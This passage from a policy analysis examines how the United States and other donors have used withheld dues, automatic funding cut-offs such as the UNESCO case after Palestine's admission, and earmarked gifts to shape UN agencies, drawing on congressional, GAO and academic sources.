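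The United States eventually resumed paying most of its current dues but did not clear its arrears in return for resolution 41/213. Bite reports fears that this had given reform "a bad name" at the UN, because other members had made the changes assuming that Washington would then pay.

### An inspector general and a lower rate

Two later bargains had conditions that the UN could meet. In April 1994 Congress passed a law withholding 10% of the American payment for fiscal 1994 and 20% for fiscal 1995 unless the UN created an independent inspector general. The General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services in July, and the State Department certified in September that the office met the condition.

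This is probably the clearest case of withholding producing a specific reform. It was also an easy reform to win, because GAO and Richard Thornburgh, a departing UN under-secretary-general, had already recommended such an office, and it took no power from other members. Some members of Congress soon complained that the new office was slow and short of resources. Its supporters replied that American arrears made it hard to hire more staff.

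The more ambitious Helms-Biden law of 1999, named after Senators Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden, offered to pay old debts in stages, each after the US government had certified that the UN and its agencies had met certain conditions. The Congressional Research Service (2002) lists $100 million for fiscal 1998, $475 million for 1999 and $244 million for 2000. The law also offset $107 million that the UN owed the United States against the American debt, which brought the total to $926 million. UN records put American arrears at $1,294 million at the start of 1999, according to GAO's *United Nations*. The offer never covered all of this, because the United States refused outright to pay $472 million of it.

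The most valuable condition was a cut in the American rate. In December 2000 the Assembly lowered the maximum share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%, and in 2002 Congress barred the State Department from paying more than that. Other members' combined share rose from 75% to 78%, which increased their dues by 4% for the same budget. At the size of the 2026 budget, the cut saves the United States about $104 million a year. If the American share had stayed the same ever since, the $926 million would have bought a permanent discount for about nine years of savings at that rate, and the United States already owed most of that money.

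Helms-Biden worked better than the Kassebaum amendment partly because a percentage in a table is easier to check than "enough say over the budget". Paying in stages also reduced each side's risk. Members could wait for one payment before making the next concession, and Congress could stop paying if the UN did not meet the conditions.

### Choosing whom to pay in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has used money more selectively. In September 2025 it sent Congress a plan for the rest of that fiscal year's dues to international organizations. Congress had appropriated $1,543.5 million and then cancelled $201.8 million. The administration was holding back another $521 million that it wanted Congress to cancel. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) shows how it divided what was left, with these among the largest bills:

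| Organization | Still owed | Planned payment | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | $269.6 million | $0 | 0% |
| FAO | $117.6 million | $78.2 million | 66% |
| NATO | $81.9 million | $81.9 million | 100% |
| Organization of American States | $35.2 million | $17.6 million | 50% |
| IAEA | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | 100% |
| World Trade Organization | $28.5 million | $28.5 million | 100% |

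Of the 28 organizations on the list, 25 were to receive everything still owed to them, including the bodies that set rules for aviation, telecommunications and shipping. The UN was to receive nothing more, but the United States had already paid $327 million to its regular budget from the same fiscal year's money. That fiscal year began in October 2024, under President Biden. The $269.6 million is far below the total American debt because the plan also leaves out older debts and dues that Washington meant to pay from a later year's money.

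The State Department planned to pay nothing even though it expected to carry $95.7 million into the next year after all its planned payments, enough to cover more than a third of what it still owed the UN on this bill. The plan also named no reform that would release the money, whereas the Kassebaum amendment had at least given the UN a condition to negotiate over. The administration kept paying for organizations whose work it wanted and stopped paying for the UN, much as the State Department had favoured "responsive" agencies in 1986.

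The bargain was more explicit in April 2026, when the United States reportedly offered to pay much of its debt in return for reforms. The September payment followed, but it is hard to say whether reforms prompted it. Members had cut the budget and staff before the offer, and the United States was also close to losing its vote.

The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 makes the offer less convincing. It includes no money for the UN regular budget or peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in July that also leaves out the regular budget but lets the Secretary of State choose which peacekeeping missions to support. Neither is law, and a stopgap act keeps funding largely at 2026 levels until 11 December.

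### Do the arguments hold up?

Critics of withholding say it is unlawful. The Heritage Foundation replied in 1986 that a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. That is correct in American courts, but it does not cancel a debt to the UN, because under international law a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse breaking a treaty. Heritage's better argument was that more than a third of UN members had defaulted on some or all of their dues by 1962, and that Ambassador Goldberg had reserved the same freedom for the United States in 1965.

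But Goldberg was talking about exceptions for "certain activities", whereas the Kassebaum cap reduced payment for the entire budget, including work that Washington supported. Resolution 41/213, which the United States backed, reaffirmed that every member must pay "promptly and in full". Successive American administrations also asked Congress for money to pay the arrears, which would make little sense if they thought nothing was due. The critics have the stronger legal case, but arguing it has never got the UN the money it is owed.

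The defenders have a stronger case about influence. Large payers were losing budget votes before 1986, and for most of the next two decades they were not. Even critics conceded at the time that American pressure had started serious reform after years of talk with little result. Withholding helped to change procedures and create an oversight office, and it won a lower assessment rate for the United States, but there is much less evidence that it made the UN better run. GAO found that officials and governing bodies had spent a great deal of time managing the crisis instead of doing their work, and that programmes had slowed down.

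Critics also warn that concessions reward default. Helms-Biden supports this, since the member with the largest debt obtained a lower rate and the members that had paid on time covered the difference. The system might have collapsed if other large payers had started withholding too, but most did not. In the mid-1990s Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Canada and Spain usually paid in full by the end of the year, despite almost a decade of American arrears. The tactic depends on other large payers continuing to pay. The UN can keep running when one member withholds a fifth of its dues, but if all the large payers did so for different reasons, the Secretariat would have much less money and would face conditions that it could not meet all at once.

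## Automatic cut-offs and withdrawal: UNESCO

In 2011, two American laws barred the United States from paying the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), the specialized agency that keeps the list of World Heritage sites, after it admitted Palestine as a member. A government that withholds dues to get a reform can start paying again once it is satisfied, but President Obama wanted to keep paying and the laws did not let him. UNESCO lost 22% of its dues. The United States has since left UNESCO, rejoined and given notice that it will leave again, while Palestine has remained a member.

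### Two laws with no exceptions

The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) declared a Palestinian state in 1988 and applied to join UNESCO in April 1989. The next year Congress barred American funding for the UN or any specialized agency that gives the PLO "the same standing as member states". A 1994 law also bars funding for any UN-affiliated organization that grants full membership as a state to a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood". Neither law lets the president make an exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2014).

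An automatic law should make a threat to cut funding more believable, because other governments cannot hope that a president will relent. But if they go ahead anyway, the president has nothing to bargain with. The State Department could keep the terms of the Kassebaum amendment vague and later accept a compromise, but the Palestine laws allowed none, because an agency either has admitted Palestine as a full member or has not.

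### The vote and the lost money

In September 2011 the Palestinians also applied to join the UN itself. That requires a recommendation from the Security Council, which the Obama administration had promised to veto if necessary (Schaefer, 2011, *What Palestinian Membership Means for UNESCO*). No member can veto admission to UNESCO. A state outside the UN can join with the support of UNESCO's 58-member Executive Board and two-thirds of the votes cast in its General Conference, where every member has a seat.

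The Board voted 40 to 4 in favour of Palestinian membership on 5 October, and the General Conference approved it by 107 votes to 14 on 31 October. The 52 abstentions did not count against the application. The United States had warned members that it would suspend its funding, according to *Do Not Reward UNESCO for Granting the Palestine Authority Membership* (Schaefer, 2012). PBS reported that it did so later on the day of the General Conference vote.

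The timing made the loss worse. The United States pays UNESCO late in the year, out of the next fiscal year's money, so when the cut-off came it had paid nothing toward its 2011 bill of about $79 million. UNESCO had been spending for ten months expecting this money, and it ended the year $72 million short. It then cut its budget for 2012 and 2013 from $653 million to $465 million. This 29% cut was larger than the American share, probably because UNESCO also had to make up for what it had already spent in 2011. Israel stopped paying too, but its share was much smaller.

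Irina Bokova, then UNESCO's director-general, cut staff travel costs by 73%, consultants by 70%, and furniture and equipment by 64%. She abolished more than 40 posts and left far more empty. In December 2012, 311 of the 1,854 posts funded by dues were vacant, about one in six. She also opened an emergency fund, which had raised $75.1 million by late 2013, slightly less than one year of American dues. By then the United States had missed three years of payments. Bokova told the Executive Board that she had balanced the books but that UNESCO no longer had the resources for its broad mission.

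Obama opposed Palestine's admission, but in two successive budgets he asked Congress for almost $80 million for UNESCO and for the power to waive the laws case by case. Congress granted neither. Washington valued some of the work at risk, such as tsunami warnings and Holocaust education. Gifts from other countries paid for much of this work. Japan, for example, funded literacy classes for Afghan soldiers. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the UNESCO offices managing the classes depended on dues, so the gifts did not fully protect the classes.

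### From unpaid member to former member

The United States remained a member and still owed dues, so its debt grew by almost $80 million a year. In November 2013, the United States and Israel lost their votes in the General Conference under a UNESCO rule much like Article 19 of the UN Charter. The UN General Assembly had avoided applying the same penalty to the Soviet Union in 1964. The United States kept its seat and its vote on UNESCO's Executive Board.

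On 12 October 2017 the first Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO. *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (Blanchfield, 2017) reports that the administration cited "mounting arrears", anti-Israel bias and the need for reform. American laws had created the arrears, and unless Congress changed those laws, leaving was the only way to stop the debt from growing. Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so American membership ended on 31 December 2018. A departing member still owes its unpaid dues, which for the United States came to about $612 million, or eight years' worth.

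The United States had left once before, in December 1984, when its share of the dues was a quarter. The Reagan administration chose to leave that time, without a law forcing it to. It had given a year's notice and objected to UNESCO's treatment of Israel, its budget growth and management, and its work on international communications, which many Western governments saw as a threat to press freedom. UNESCO could address most of these complaints. During the American absence, it adopted a policy of zero budget growth, reduced its staff, moved some of the remaining staff out of Paris and created an internal oversight service.

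The reforms did not bring US funding back quickly. *UNESCO Membership* (McHugh, 2003) reports that in the 1990s the US government gave budget pressures as its reason for staying out. The US rejoined in October 2003, almost 19 years after leaving, and owed no dues for the years in between. While it was a non-member it kept making voluntary contributions, so it could choose which UNESCO work to support without paying for the rest.

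### Replacing the American share

After the United States left in 2018, the remaining members could have kept UNESCO's budget whole by paying about 28% more each, but they let it shrink. They owed $534.6 million in dues for 2020–21 and again for 2022–23. With the United States back, total dues rose to $685.4 million for 2024–25, and the other members' 78% share was still $534.6 million.

UNESCO's growth came from gifts. Goitsemang (2026), in *Review of management and administration*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, gives the amounts in each approved two-year budget up to 2024–25:

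| Budget period | Dues | Gifts | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | $653.0 million | $462.8 million | Stops paying in October 2011 |
| 2012–13 | $653.0 million (later cut to $465 million) | $540.8 million | Member, not paying |
| 2014–15 | $653.0 million | $402.4 million | Member, not paying |
| 2016–17 | $667.0 million | $392.0 million | Member, not paying |
| 2018–19 | $595.2 million | $600.2 million | Leaves at the end of 2018 |
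| 2020–21 | $534.6 million | $767.6 million | Not a member |
| 2022–23 | $534.6 million | $886.0 million | Returns in July 2023 |
| 2024–25 | $685.4 million | $1,089.7 million | Member |

The dues for 2012–17 include an American share that never arrived, so UNESCO had much less to spend than the table suggests.

Because gifts grew so much, UNESCO depended less on the United States even after the country returned. The United States owed 22% of the dues in both 2010–11 and 2024–25, but this amount fell from about 13% of the whole budget to about 8%. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) reports that Audrey Azoulay, Bokova's successor, cited the 8% in July 2025 when she argued that UNESCO was now "better protected in financial terms".

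About 85% of gifts to UNESCO are tightly earmarked, according to Goitsemang, who found that donors' priorities had increasingly displaced those that members had agreed on together. Gifts also pay for staff and for statutory work that dues ought to cover. Nearly half of UNESCO's personnel are consultants or on service contracts. UNESCO partly remedies this job insecurity by charging gifts for management costs and putting the money in a special account, which pays for some fixed-term posts so that they do not end with any one donor's project.

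China gained influence through both its regular-budget contributions and its gifts. By 2020 it was the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget. Cottiero and Haggard report that its gifts have supported education projects in Africa with Chinese institutions, heritage sites in China, and projects that complement its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. They also describe how UNESCO dropped a Uyghur linguist from the speakers at a conference in February 2025 after he had criticized China's treatment of Uyghurs, though they don't show that money was the reason.

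UNESCO thus made itself less vulnerable to funding cut-offs but easier for donors to influence. That may be tolerable for an agency that runs schools programmes and protects monuments, but it would be much riskier for a compute custodian whose donors were also waiting for it to grant them permits.

### The return and the next exit

In December 2022 Congress passed the kind of waiver it had refused Obama. The United States rejoined UNESCO on 10 July 2023 and pledged to pay its $612 million in arrears. Two years later, China's foreign ministry was still complaining that the United States had long left its arrears unpaid.

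By then the second Trump administration had given notice again, on 22 July 2025. The State Department objected to Palestine's membership, to "divisive social and cultural causes" and to UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals. The United States remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025).

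UNESCO had 17 months to prepare this time, whereas in 2011 the money stopped in a day. In November 2025 the General Conference set dues at $342.7 million for 2026 and $267.3 million for 2027, a drop of 22%. Members suspected that the United States might not pay for its final year, so they asked for a second spending plan of $534.6 million in case the two departing members (the United States and one other) paid nothing for 2026, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Revised Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2026). They also found a one-off $31 million, made up of $23 million left over in the account for management costs and $8 million that the departing members had paid into UNESCO's working capital fund.

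The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, the part of UNESCO that coordinates ocean research and tsunami warnings, would get $16.3 million from dues under the lower plan, 23% less than in 2024–25. Its staff costs would rise slightly, so the money for everything else would fall by 57%, from $9.0 million to $3.9 million. Early warning services would get about $440,000 from dues for their activities, down from $1.09 million, and the commission hopes that donors will add $3.4 million. If they do, nearly nine-tenths of that programme's activity budget would come from donations.

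UNESCO's hiring was delayed despite a long notice period. Members gave the secretariat a $100 million advance to cover salaries and fixed costs for the first four months of 2026, but UNESCO could not appoint anyone until the Executive Board approved the detailed budget in April. In the meantime, a quarter of UNESCO's regular posts were vacant, according to its *Update on the Programme & Budget 2026-2027*.

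### Did the threat work?

The automatic cut-off failed at UNESCO. Members admitted Palestine knowing they would lose US funding, and they never reversed the decision. The United States eventually gave way, rejoining in 2023 with Palestine still a member. One likely reason is that the governments that voted for admission lost little by it. The cut-off harmed the secretariat and the people who used its programmes, and the United States lost its vote.

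It is harder to tell whether the laws deterred other agencies from admitting Palestine. Susan Rice, then the American ambassador to the UN, told a House subcommittee in March 2012 that the laws were meant as a deterrent but no longer worked as one after UNESCO's vote. Opponents of a waiver replied that waiving the laws would give Palestine a "green light" to apply across the UN system. The Congressional Research Service reports both views without choosing between them.

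Some of the history supports the opponents of a waiver. UNESCO put off the PLO's application for 22 years, and at least one of the laws was in force for almost all of that time, although the peace talks of the 1990s gave governments another reason to wait. UNESCO's vote did not set off a series of admissions elsewhere. In November 2012 the General Assembly voted by 138 to 9 to make Palestine a "non-member observer state", a status that carries no vote and does not trigger the American laws. The next specialized agency that Palestine joined, in 2018, was the UN Industrial Development Organization, which had no American dues to lose because the United States had left in 1996. Palestine's failure to join the UN itself is weak evidence of the laws' effect, because the United States can veto its admission with or without a funding law.

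The pattern suggests that the laws steered Palestine away from agencies that stood to lose American money, though the 2018 case alone would not be enough to show this. The laws did not reverse an admission once it had happened, and under Obama they stopped the United States from funding an agency that his administration wanted to support.

### Leaving 66 bodies

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organizations. Human Rights Watch reports that in January 2026 his administration announced it would leave 66 of them. According to Legis1, the United States is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies, in addition to its separate exit from WHO.

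Leaving some of these bodies saves less than leaving UNESCO. UNESCO bills its own members, so a state that leaves stops owing new dues. The list also includes parts of the UN itself, such as its regional economic commissions, which the UN's regular budget supports. The United States can stop attending their meetings and end its voluntary contributions, but as a UN member it still owes its share of their cost.

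## How earmarked money shifts decisions to donors

UNESCO came to rely on earmarked gifts after it lost the American dues. Other UN organizations have also come to rely more on earmarked money, though without losing a member. Since the 1980s their largest contributors have held dues down and paid separately for the work they favour. Many of these donors mean well, but funding a secretariat this way can change what it does even if no government makes a threat.

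### Freezing the dues

In the 1980s, large payers pressed for zero real growth, under which a budget rises only with inflation and so pays for the same amount of work every year. In the 1990s they often pressed for zero nominal growth, under which the budget does not rise at all and inflation gradually reduces what it can buy. They coordinate through the Geneva Group, an informal club of mostly Western governments formed in 1964, whose members each pay at least about 1% of the UN's dues. The group agrees on a position before an agency's governing body meets. Its members together pay more than half of the dues, and governing bodies usually settle budgets by consensus, so a secretariat gains little by proposing a figure the group has already rejected.

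Suppose an agency starts with $100 million in dues, which covers all its work. Its costs rise by 2.5% a year, and each year its members give it 2% more to do. After 20 years the work costs $243.5 million, and the rule for dues determines how much of that they cover:

| Budget rule | Dues after 20 years | Left for donors to pay | Donors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero real growth | $163.9 million | $79.6 million | 33% |
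| Zero nominal growth | $100.0 million | $143.5 million | 59% |

The members approved all of this work, but donors now choose which parts of the unfunded remainder go ahead.

A governing body can sometimes cancel out the donors' choices. Suppose it wants to split a budget of 100 equally between vaccination and clinics. If donors give 40, all for vaccination, the governing body can add 10 from members' dues and put the other 50 into clinics, as it wanted. If donors give 70 for vaccination, clinics can get at most 30. So donors start to change the split once their gifts for a task exceed what the members would have spent on it. In practice they reach that point sooner, because dues are largely committed to salaries, buildings and meetings, and freezing the dues brings it closer every year.

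A very large payer has a financial reason to favor earmarking. If members add $100 million to the UN's regular budget, the United States owes $22 million of it, which it could instead spend on projects of its own choosing. Paying the dues is the better deal only if the United States wanted more than 22% of the extra work anyway. The threshold is about 5.7% for Germany and lower still for most other European donors.

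Yet European governments earmark heavily too, so this can't be the whole reason. One government cannot raise the dues alone, but it can offer a gift whenever it likes. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) points out that parliaments and auditors also want to know what their country's aid achieved. An organization pools its donors' core money, whereas the donor to an earmarked project can claim the results as its own.

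### One grant from proposal to report

Suppose a government has $10 million to spend on disease surveillance over three years. An official in its aid ministry talks to the surveillance unit of a UN health agency, whose staff know which countries and diseases the ministry cares about. The staff write a proposal to match those interests, covering two countries that matter to the donor's foreign policy. The agency's governing body, which takes no part in these talks, would have put other countries first.

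WHO's constitution lets its members accept a gift if the conditions are consistent with the organization's "objective and policies", and the members have delegated that decision to the director-general (Daugirdas 2021, *Funding Global Governance*). WHO's objective is the highest possible level of health for everyone, which almost any health project serves. The director-general can therefore refuse a gift that contradicts WHO's work, but has no obvious ground for refusing one that is less urgent than something else. The governing body has approved a broad category of gifts in advance, so it never compares the $10 million project with other work the same staff could do.

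WHO's lawyers look for improper conditions. Some donors have tried to stop WHO from using their money in countries they have sanctioned, or to make it hire their nationals. But Daugirdas found no formal list of forbidden conditions. An official who objects to a condition risks losing the money and annoying a member government, so officials face strong pressure to make exceptions. After enough exceptions, they may stop seeing the condition as a problem.

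The project also needs payroll, office space, purchasing and auditing. Agencies add a percentage to each grant for these overheads. The UN Secretariat's standard rate is 13%, though some donors pay less. If supporting the $10 million project costs 13%, or $1.3 million, and the donor pays 7%, or $700,000, the agency has to find the remaining $600,000. This usually comes from dues or core gifts, so members that had no say in the project help pay for it. No overhead rate fully covers the agency's existing network of offices and experts, such as the UNESCO offices that supported Japan's literacy classes in Afghanistan.

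Next the unit hires people, often on contracts that end with the grant. An agency official supervises them, but their jobs once the grant ends depend on whether the donor renews it. Even if nobody tells them to, they have good reason to answer the donor's questions first, soften findings that would embarrass it, and propose a next phase it will like.

Insecure contracts are common in the UN system. Daugirdas cites a report by UN inspectors from the early 2010s that found about 45% of the workforce lacked regular staff contracts. She also draws on Andrés Muñoz Mosquera, a legal adviser at NATO, who distinguishes loyalty to an organization's goals from loyalty to the organization itself. Temporary employees may care a great deal about stopping epidemics but still see little reason to turn down a gift that might harm the agency in ten years.

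Finally, the unit reports to the donor, usually in more detail than the governing body sees. WHO publishes each donor's name and the amount it gave, and lists earmarked gifts as a category, but Daugirdas found that it did not disclose what the gifts were earmarked for or what other conditions they carried. The UN's human rights office published no more. Other members could not tell from these accounts whether one country had paid for all the work on, say, a safety standard that affected its own industry.

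### Individual choice in place of collective decision

When each donor picks its own projects, nobody decides on the organization's programme as a whole. *Money and multilateralism* (Graham 2015) argues that funding rules are therefore themselves a form of government. Under mandatory dues, members decide together how to spend the money. If gifts are voluntary but donors may not earmark them, each donor decides how much to give, while the members still decide how to spend it. If donors may earmark their gifts, each donor decides both. She considers the UN "increasingly bilateral", with many of its projects resembling arrangements between one donor and one agency.

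The UN has used each of these arrangements in turn. In its early decades it paid for technical help to poor countries through two voluntary programmes that prohibited earmarks. In the 1960s the Netherlands and Sweden offered extra money for specific purposes. To accept such money, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which had taken over both programmes, lifted the prohibition in 1967. According to *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham, 2024), neither country meant to take control away from the governing bodies; both supported the UN and wanted it to do more. Graham's earlier article, *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, argues that states with this attitude had more reason to introduce flexible rules than states that wanted to restrain the UN.

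The consequences took about 40 years to appear. Donors had at first given earmarked money on top of their core contributions, but they began to give it instead of them. The rule that had helped the UN expand then let donors constrain it. By 2021 donors had earmarked nearly 80% of the contributions to the UN's development and humanitarian work. This happened without anyone having to propose a Charter amendment or any large group of members having to vote away its own power.

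The Kassebaum amendment had failed to win votes in proportion to dues. Earmarking gives large payers much of the influence that weighted voting would have given them, since they can direct their own money even if other members disagree. Graham's *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* finds that wealthy states made this substitution in climate finance. They used weighted votes in climate funds attached to development banks, but sought loose earmarking rules in funds within the UN system, where members expect equal votes. Research on UN agencies fits this explanation. It finds that donors with more of their own nationals in a secretariat tend to attach less restrictive earmarks, perhaps because they already have another way to influence it.

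Graham's argument is convincing about who has authority, because the governing body cannot choose the purpose of a contribution if the donor may choose it. But the organization may still do what it would have done without earmarking, either because the donor chooses what the members wanted or because the members can move their own money to compensate.

### Trojan multilateralism

*Trojan Multilateralism* (Sridhar and Woods, 2013) examines what donors got for their money from WHO and the World Bank. The title compares their funding to the Trojan horse because wealthy governments appear to be giving to a shared institution but use the money to advance their own national goals within it.

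Around 2000, donors set up the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and GAVI, which pays for vaccines. Both concentrate on a few diseases and depend on voluntary contributions, which they must win again every few years by showing results. Donors liked this model and began to fund two older institutions, WHO and the World Bank, in a similar way. The Bank's trust funds for health (accounts that hold donors' gifts for agreed purposes) grew from $95 million in 2003–04 to $2.4 billion in 2006–07, almost as much as its own health lending.

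At WHO, where voluntary money made up 77% of the 2008–09 budget of $4.2 billion, dues and gifts paid for quite different things. The dollar amounts here follow from the percentages that Sridhar and Woods report:

| Area of work | Share of dues budget | Approximate amount | Share of voluntary money | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 25% | $240 million | 60% | $1,960 million |
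| Non-communicable diseases, such as cancer | 8% | $77 million | 3.9% | $127 million |
| Injuries | 4.7% | $45 million | 3.4% | $111 million |

WHO's members put 8% of their dues into non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, but these illnesses received under 5% of the whole budget. More than half went to infectious diseases. The programmes for non-communicable diseases became a smaller part of the organization, though they did not lose money to donors' preferred causes, since donors gave them more than WHO spent on them from dues.

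Non-communicable diseases already caused most deaths worldwide but got a third as much from the dues budget as infectious diseases did, so Sridhar and Woods's view that this budget roughly matched the world's disease burden is doubtful. The dues budget also may not reflect what members wanted, because they knew donors would pay for infectious diseases and may have put less of their own money there as a result. If so, the gap between the members' wishes and the final budget was smaller than it appears in the table.

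A donor can also use a gift to influence work it does not pay for. The International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries on easy terms, depends on new contributions from governments every few years. In the late 1990s it accounted for only about a quarter of the Bank's lending, and the United States supplied about a fifth of its contributions. Yet the United States had used the threat of giving less to obtain changes across the whole Bank. In the late 1970s the Bank promised not to lend to Vietnam, because Congress might otherwise have rejected the American contribution. In 1993 the United States tied its money to the creation of an independent panel to investigate complaints about Bank projects, a change many people would call an improvement.

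Sridhar and Woods also found limits to donor control. WHO usually knows more about its work than any one government, partly because the director-general appoints the outside experts and receives their reports. It also has six regional offices, each with a director elected by the region's members, which makes it hard for any one government to supervise WHO closely. Donors have responded by asking for more reports and evaluations.

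### Does earmarking make projects worse?

Heinzel and colleagues tested whether the control donors gain by earmarking money leads to poorer work. They studied 7,571 projects approved at five development lenders between 1990 and 2020, comparing projects funded at least partly by earmarked gifts with those that used only core money. They used the ratings that each lender's evaluators gave to the lender's own performance, converted to a scale from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 6 (very satisfactory), and adjusted for differences between countries, sectors and years.

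Earmarked projects scored about 0.06 points lower overall. The results for the separate lenders, which use slightly fewer projects in total, vary a good deal:

| Lender | Projects | Rating of earmarked projects compared with others | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 6,246 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Asian Development Bank | 832 | −0.03 | No |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 251 | +0.20 | No |
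| African Development Bank | 179 | −0.39 | Yes |
| Caribbean Development Bank | 14 | −0.18 | No |

The difference of 0.07 points on a six-point scale is small, and it is in ratings of how well the Bank did its job. Heinzel and colleagues did not find the same result when they used ratings of what the projects achieved. The result also depended on the threshold they used to count a project as successful.

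The effect on costs was larger. They estimated from World Bank records for about 3,100 projects that earmarked projects cost roughly 1.5 times as much to supervise each year. They suggest the Bank may prevent some of the damage by assigning more staff time to these projects, which would help explain why ratings fell so little.

Donors might also choose weaker projects for political reasons, so earmarked projects could score badly even if the extra paperwork did no harm. To address this, Heinzel and colleagues predicted whether each project was earmarked from how common earmarking was for its type of World Bank loan that year, since donors prefer some types to others. They then compared ratings using these predictions. This only works if the type of loan does not affect ratings in some other way, which they tried to ensure by controlling for the average rating of similar loans.

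The estimated loss rose to about 0.47 points, seven times the simpler estimate. But the same method implies that earmarked projects cost about 20 times as much to supervise, which is hard to believe. Its results probably reflect other differences between types of loan, so the smaller estimates are more credible.

Newer work by overlapping groups of researchers similarly suggests that aid through international organizations may be less effective if donors attach too many conditions. Reinsberg's *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations* extends the question from individual projects to whole organizations. Progress had been slow partly because nobody had collected the data systematically, which Reinsberg, Heinzel and Siauwijaya set out to do in *Tracking earmarked funding to international organizations*. Nearly all of this research concerns development aid.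 It measures how well organizations work, but an organization could be efficient and still do only what its donors want.

### Spending and staff

Research on UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, comes closer to measuring donors' influence. Few organizations depend more on donations. The UN's general budget covered only 1% of UNHCR's budget in 2022, according to Forced Migration Review, and UNHCR reports that just 15% of its voluntary income in 2017 was unearmarked. If donations shift an organization toward its donors' interests, the effect should be visible at UNHCR.

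Political scientists compiled UNHCR's finances from 1967 to 2016 and checked whether it spent more in countries that mattered to its main donors for political or economic reasons or because they were nearby. They scored each country by combining how much each donor cared about it with how much influence that donor had. They found that donors' interests affected where the money went, but that UNHCR served its worldwide mandate fairly consistently over the half-century, and donor influence worked against the mandate only in limited cases. The effect was strongest in prominent refugee crises within Europe.

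This is good evidence that gift-funded agencies don't simply obey their donors, but it is weaker evidence about any single decision, because a pattern over 50 years can include exceptions in which one donor got its way. *Political Survival as a Motive in Decision-Making* used internal American and UNHCR documents to study the agency's choices during the Rwandan refugee crisis. It concludes that UNHCR acted to survive as an organization, and so had to satisfy its donors and host governments while still appearing to follow its mandate. Which of these mattered most varied with the circumstances. The two findings are compatible, since an agency that needs to look faithful to its mandate will spend most of its money in line with it.

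Gifts also change who works in a secretariat. Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, studied financial and staff records from 15 UN agencies over several years. Agencies that received more money in gifts hired more people. But the more an agency depended on gifts, the smaller the permanent share of its workforce became in the following years.

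The order of events suggests that income affected contracts, not the reverse. A budget freeze could still have caused both changes, by raising the share of income that came from gifts and making managers wary of permanent posts. Managers also have good reason not to promise someone a 30-year career on a three-year grant. Ege and Bauer treat the loss of permanent posts as a threat to staff autonomy, and the $10 million grant illustrates why that is plausible. But they measured contracts, which don't show whether staff gave way to donors.

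### The case for earmarks

The best argument for earmarks is that organizations would have much less money without them. Heinzel and colleagues found that core funding for development organizations stayed fairly stable from 1990 to 2020, while earmarked funding grew from almost nothing to about half of the total. They conclude that earmarked money mostly came on top of core money. This seems to contradict Graham's view that donors now use earmarked money as a substitute for core money, but both can be right. Core funding might have grown if donors had not been able to earmark, though nobody can observe what they would have done. Even Graham expects that a return to core funding would probably leave the UN system with less money overall.

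If donors could not earmark, many would presumably give more aid directly to other governments. Studies generally find that international organizations spend aid more effectively than individual donor governments do. An earmarked World Bank project might therefore be slightly worse than a core-funded one but still better than the project the donor would have run alone.

Secretariats also ask for earmarked money. When donors cut their aid budgets in the 1990s, development organizations created trust funds to attract new gifts, some from private foundations. The officials who write the proposals have influence too, because they know what is feasible and can persuade a ministry to pay for something it had not thought of. But they also learn which proposals succeed and stop writing the ones that don't, so a secretariat's enthusiasm for a project is poor evidence that it would have chosen the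 project with unearmarked money.

Some donors want to fund what the organization is supposed to do anyway. The Loop's *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid*, a 2026 summary of a statistical study of UN humanitarian appeals from 2000 to 2021, reports that governments give more where needs are most severe. But appeals also attract more money when a crisis involves many refugees, while the number of people displaced within their own country makes less difference. This may be because refugees cross borders and so become other governments' concern.

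Voluntary contributions don't necessarily stop an organization from criticizing its donors either. The UN human rights office got 63% of its $179 million budget from such contributions in 2019, and the High Commissioner who runs it often criticizes governments, including some donors. Having many donors probably helps the office. Daugirdas contrasts it with the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, where Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80% of the budget and the UN's regular budget paid for only eight of more than 150 staff. Outside observers have suggested that this funding explains why the counter-terrorism office shows little interest in human rights abuses committed in the name of fighting terrorism.

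### When spending matches donors' interests

When an agency spends most in the countries its donors care about, the donors may be steering it, or it may be following need. A war on a donor's border produces refugees and also worries the donor, so an agency that followed need alone would still spend heavily there. To detect steering, researchers have to show that a country got more than its needs would justify. The UNHCR research tried to do this, though even its European result might partly reflect higher rents and wages, which make it more expensive to help each refugee.

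Donors also choose whom to fund. A government that cares about malaria will give to an organization that already works on malaria, so their priorities will match before any money changes hands. Comparisons of lenders have a similar problem. About 70% of World Bank and IMF money goes to countries aligned with the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies. This share is weak evidence of favouritism unless we also know how many eligible borrowers are aligned with the G7 and how likely each is to repay. The same researchers found no such pattern at the UN, where members have equal votes. Other work on four development banks found that staff assessments of a country's institutions affected lending more than donors' strategic interests did.

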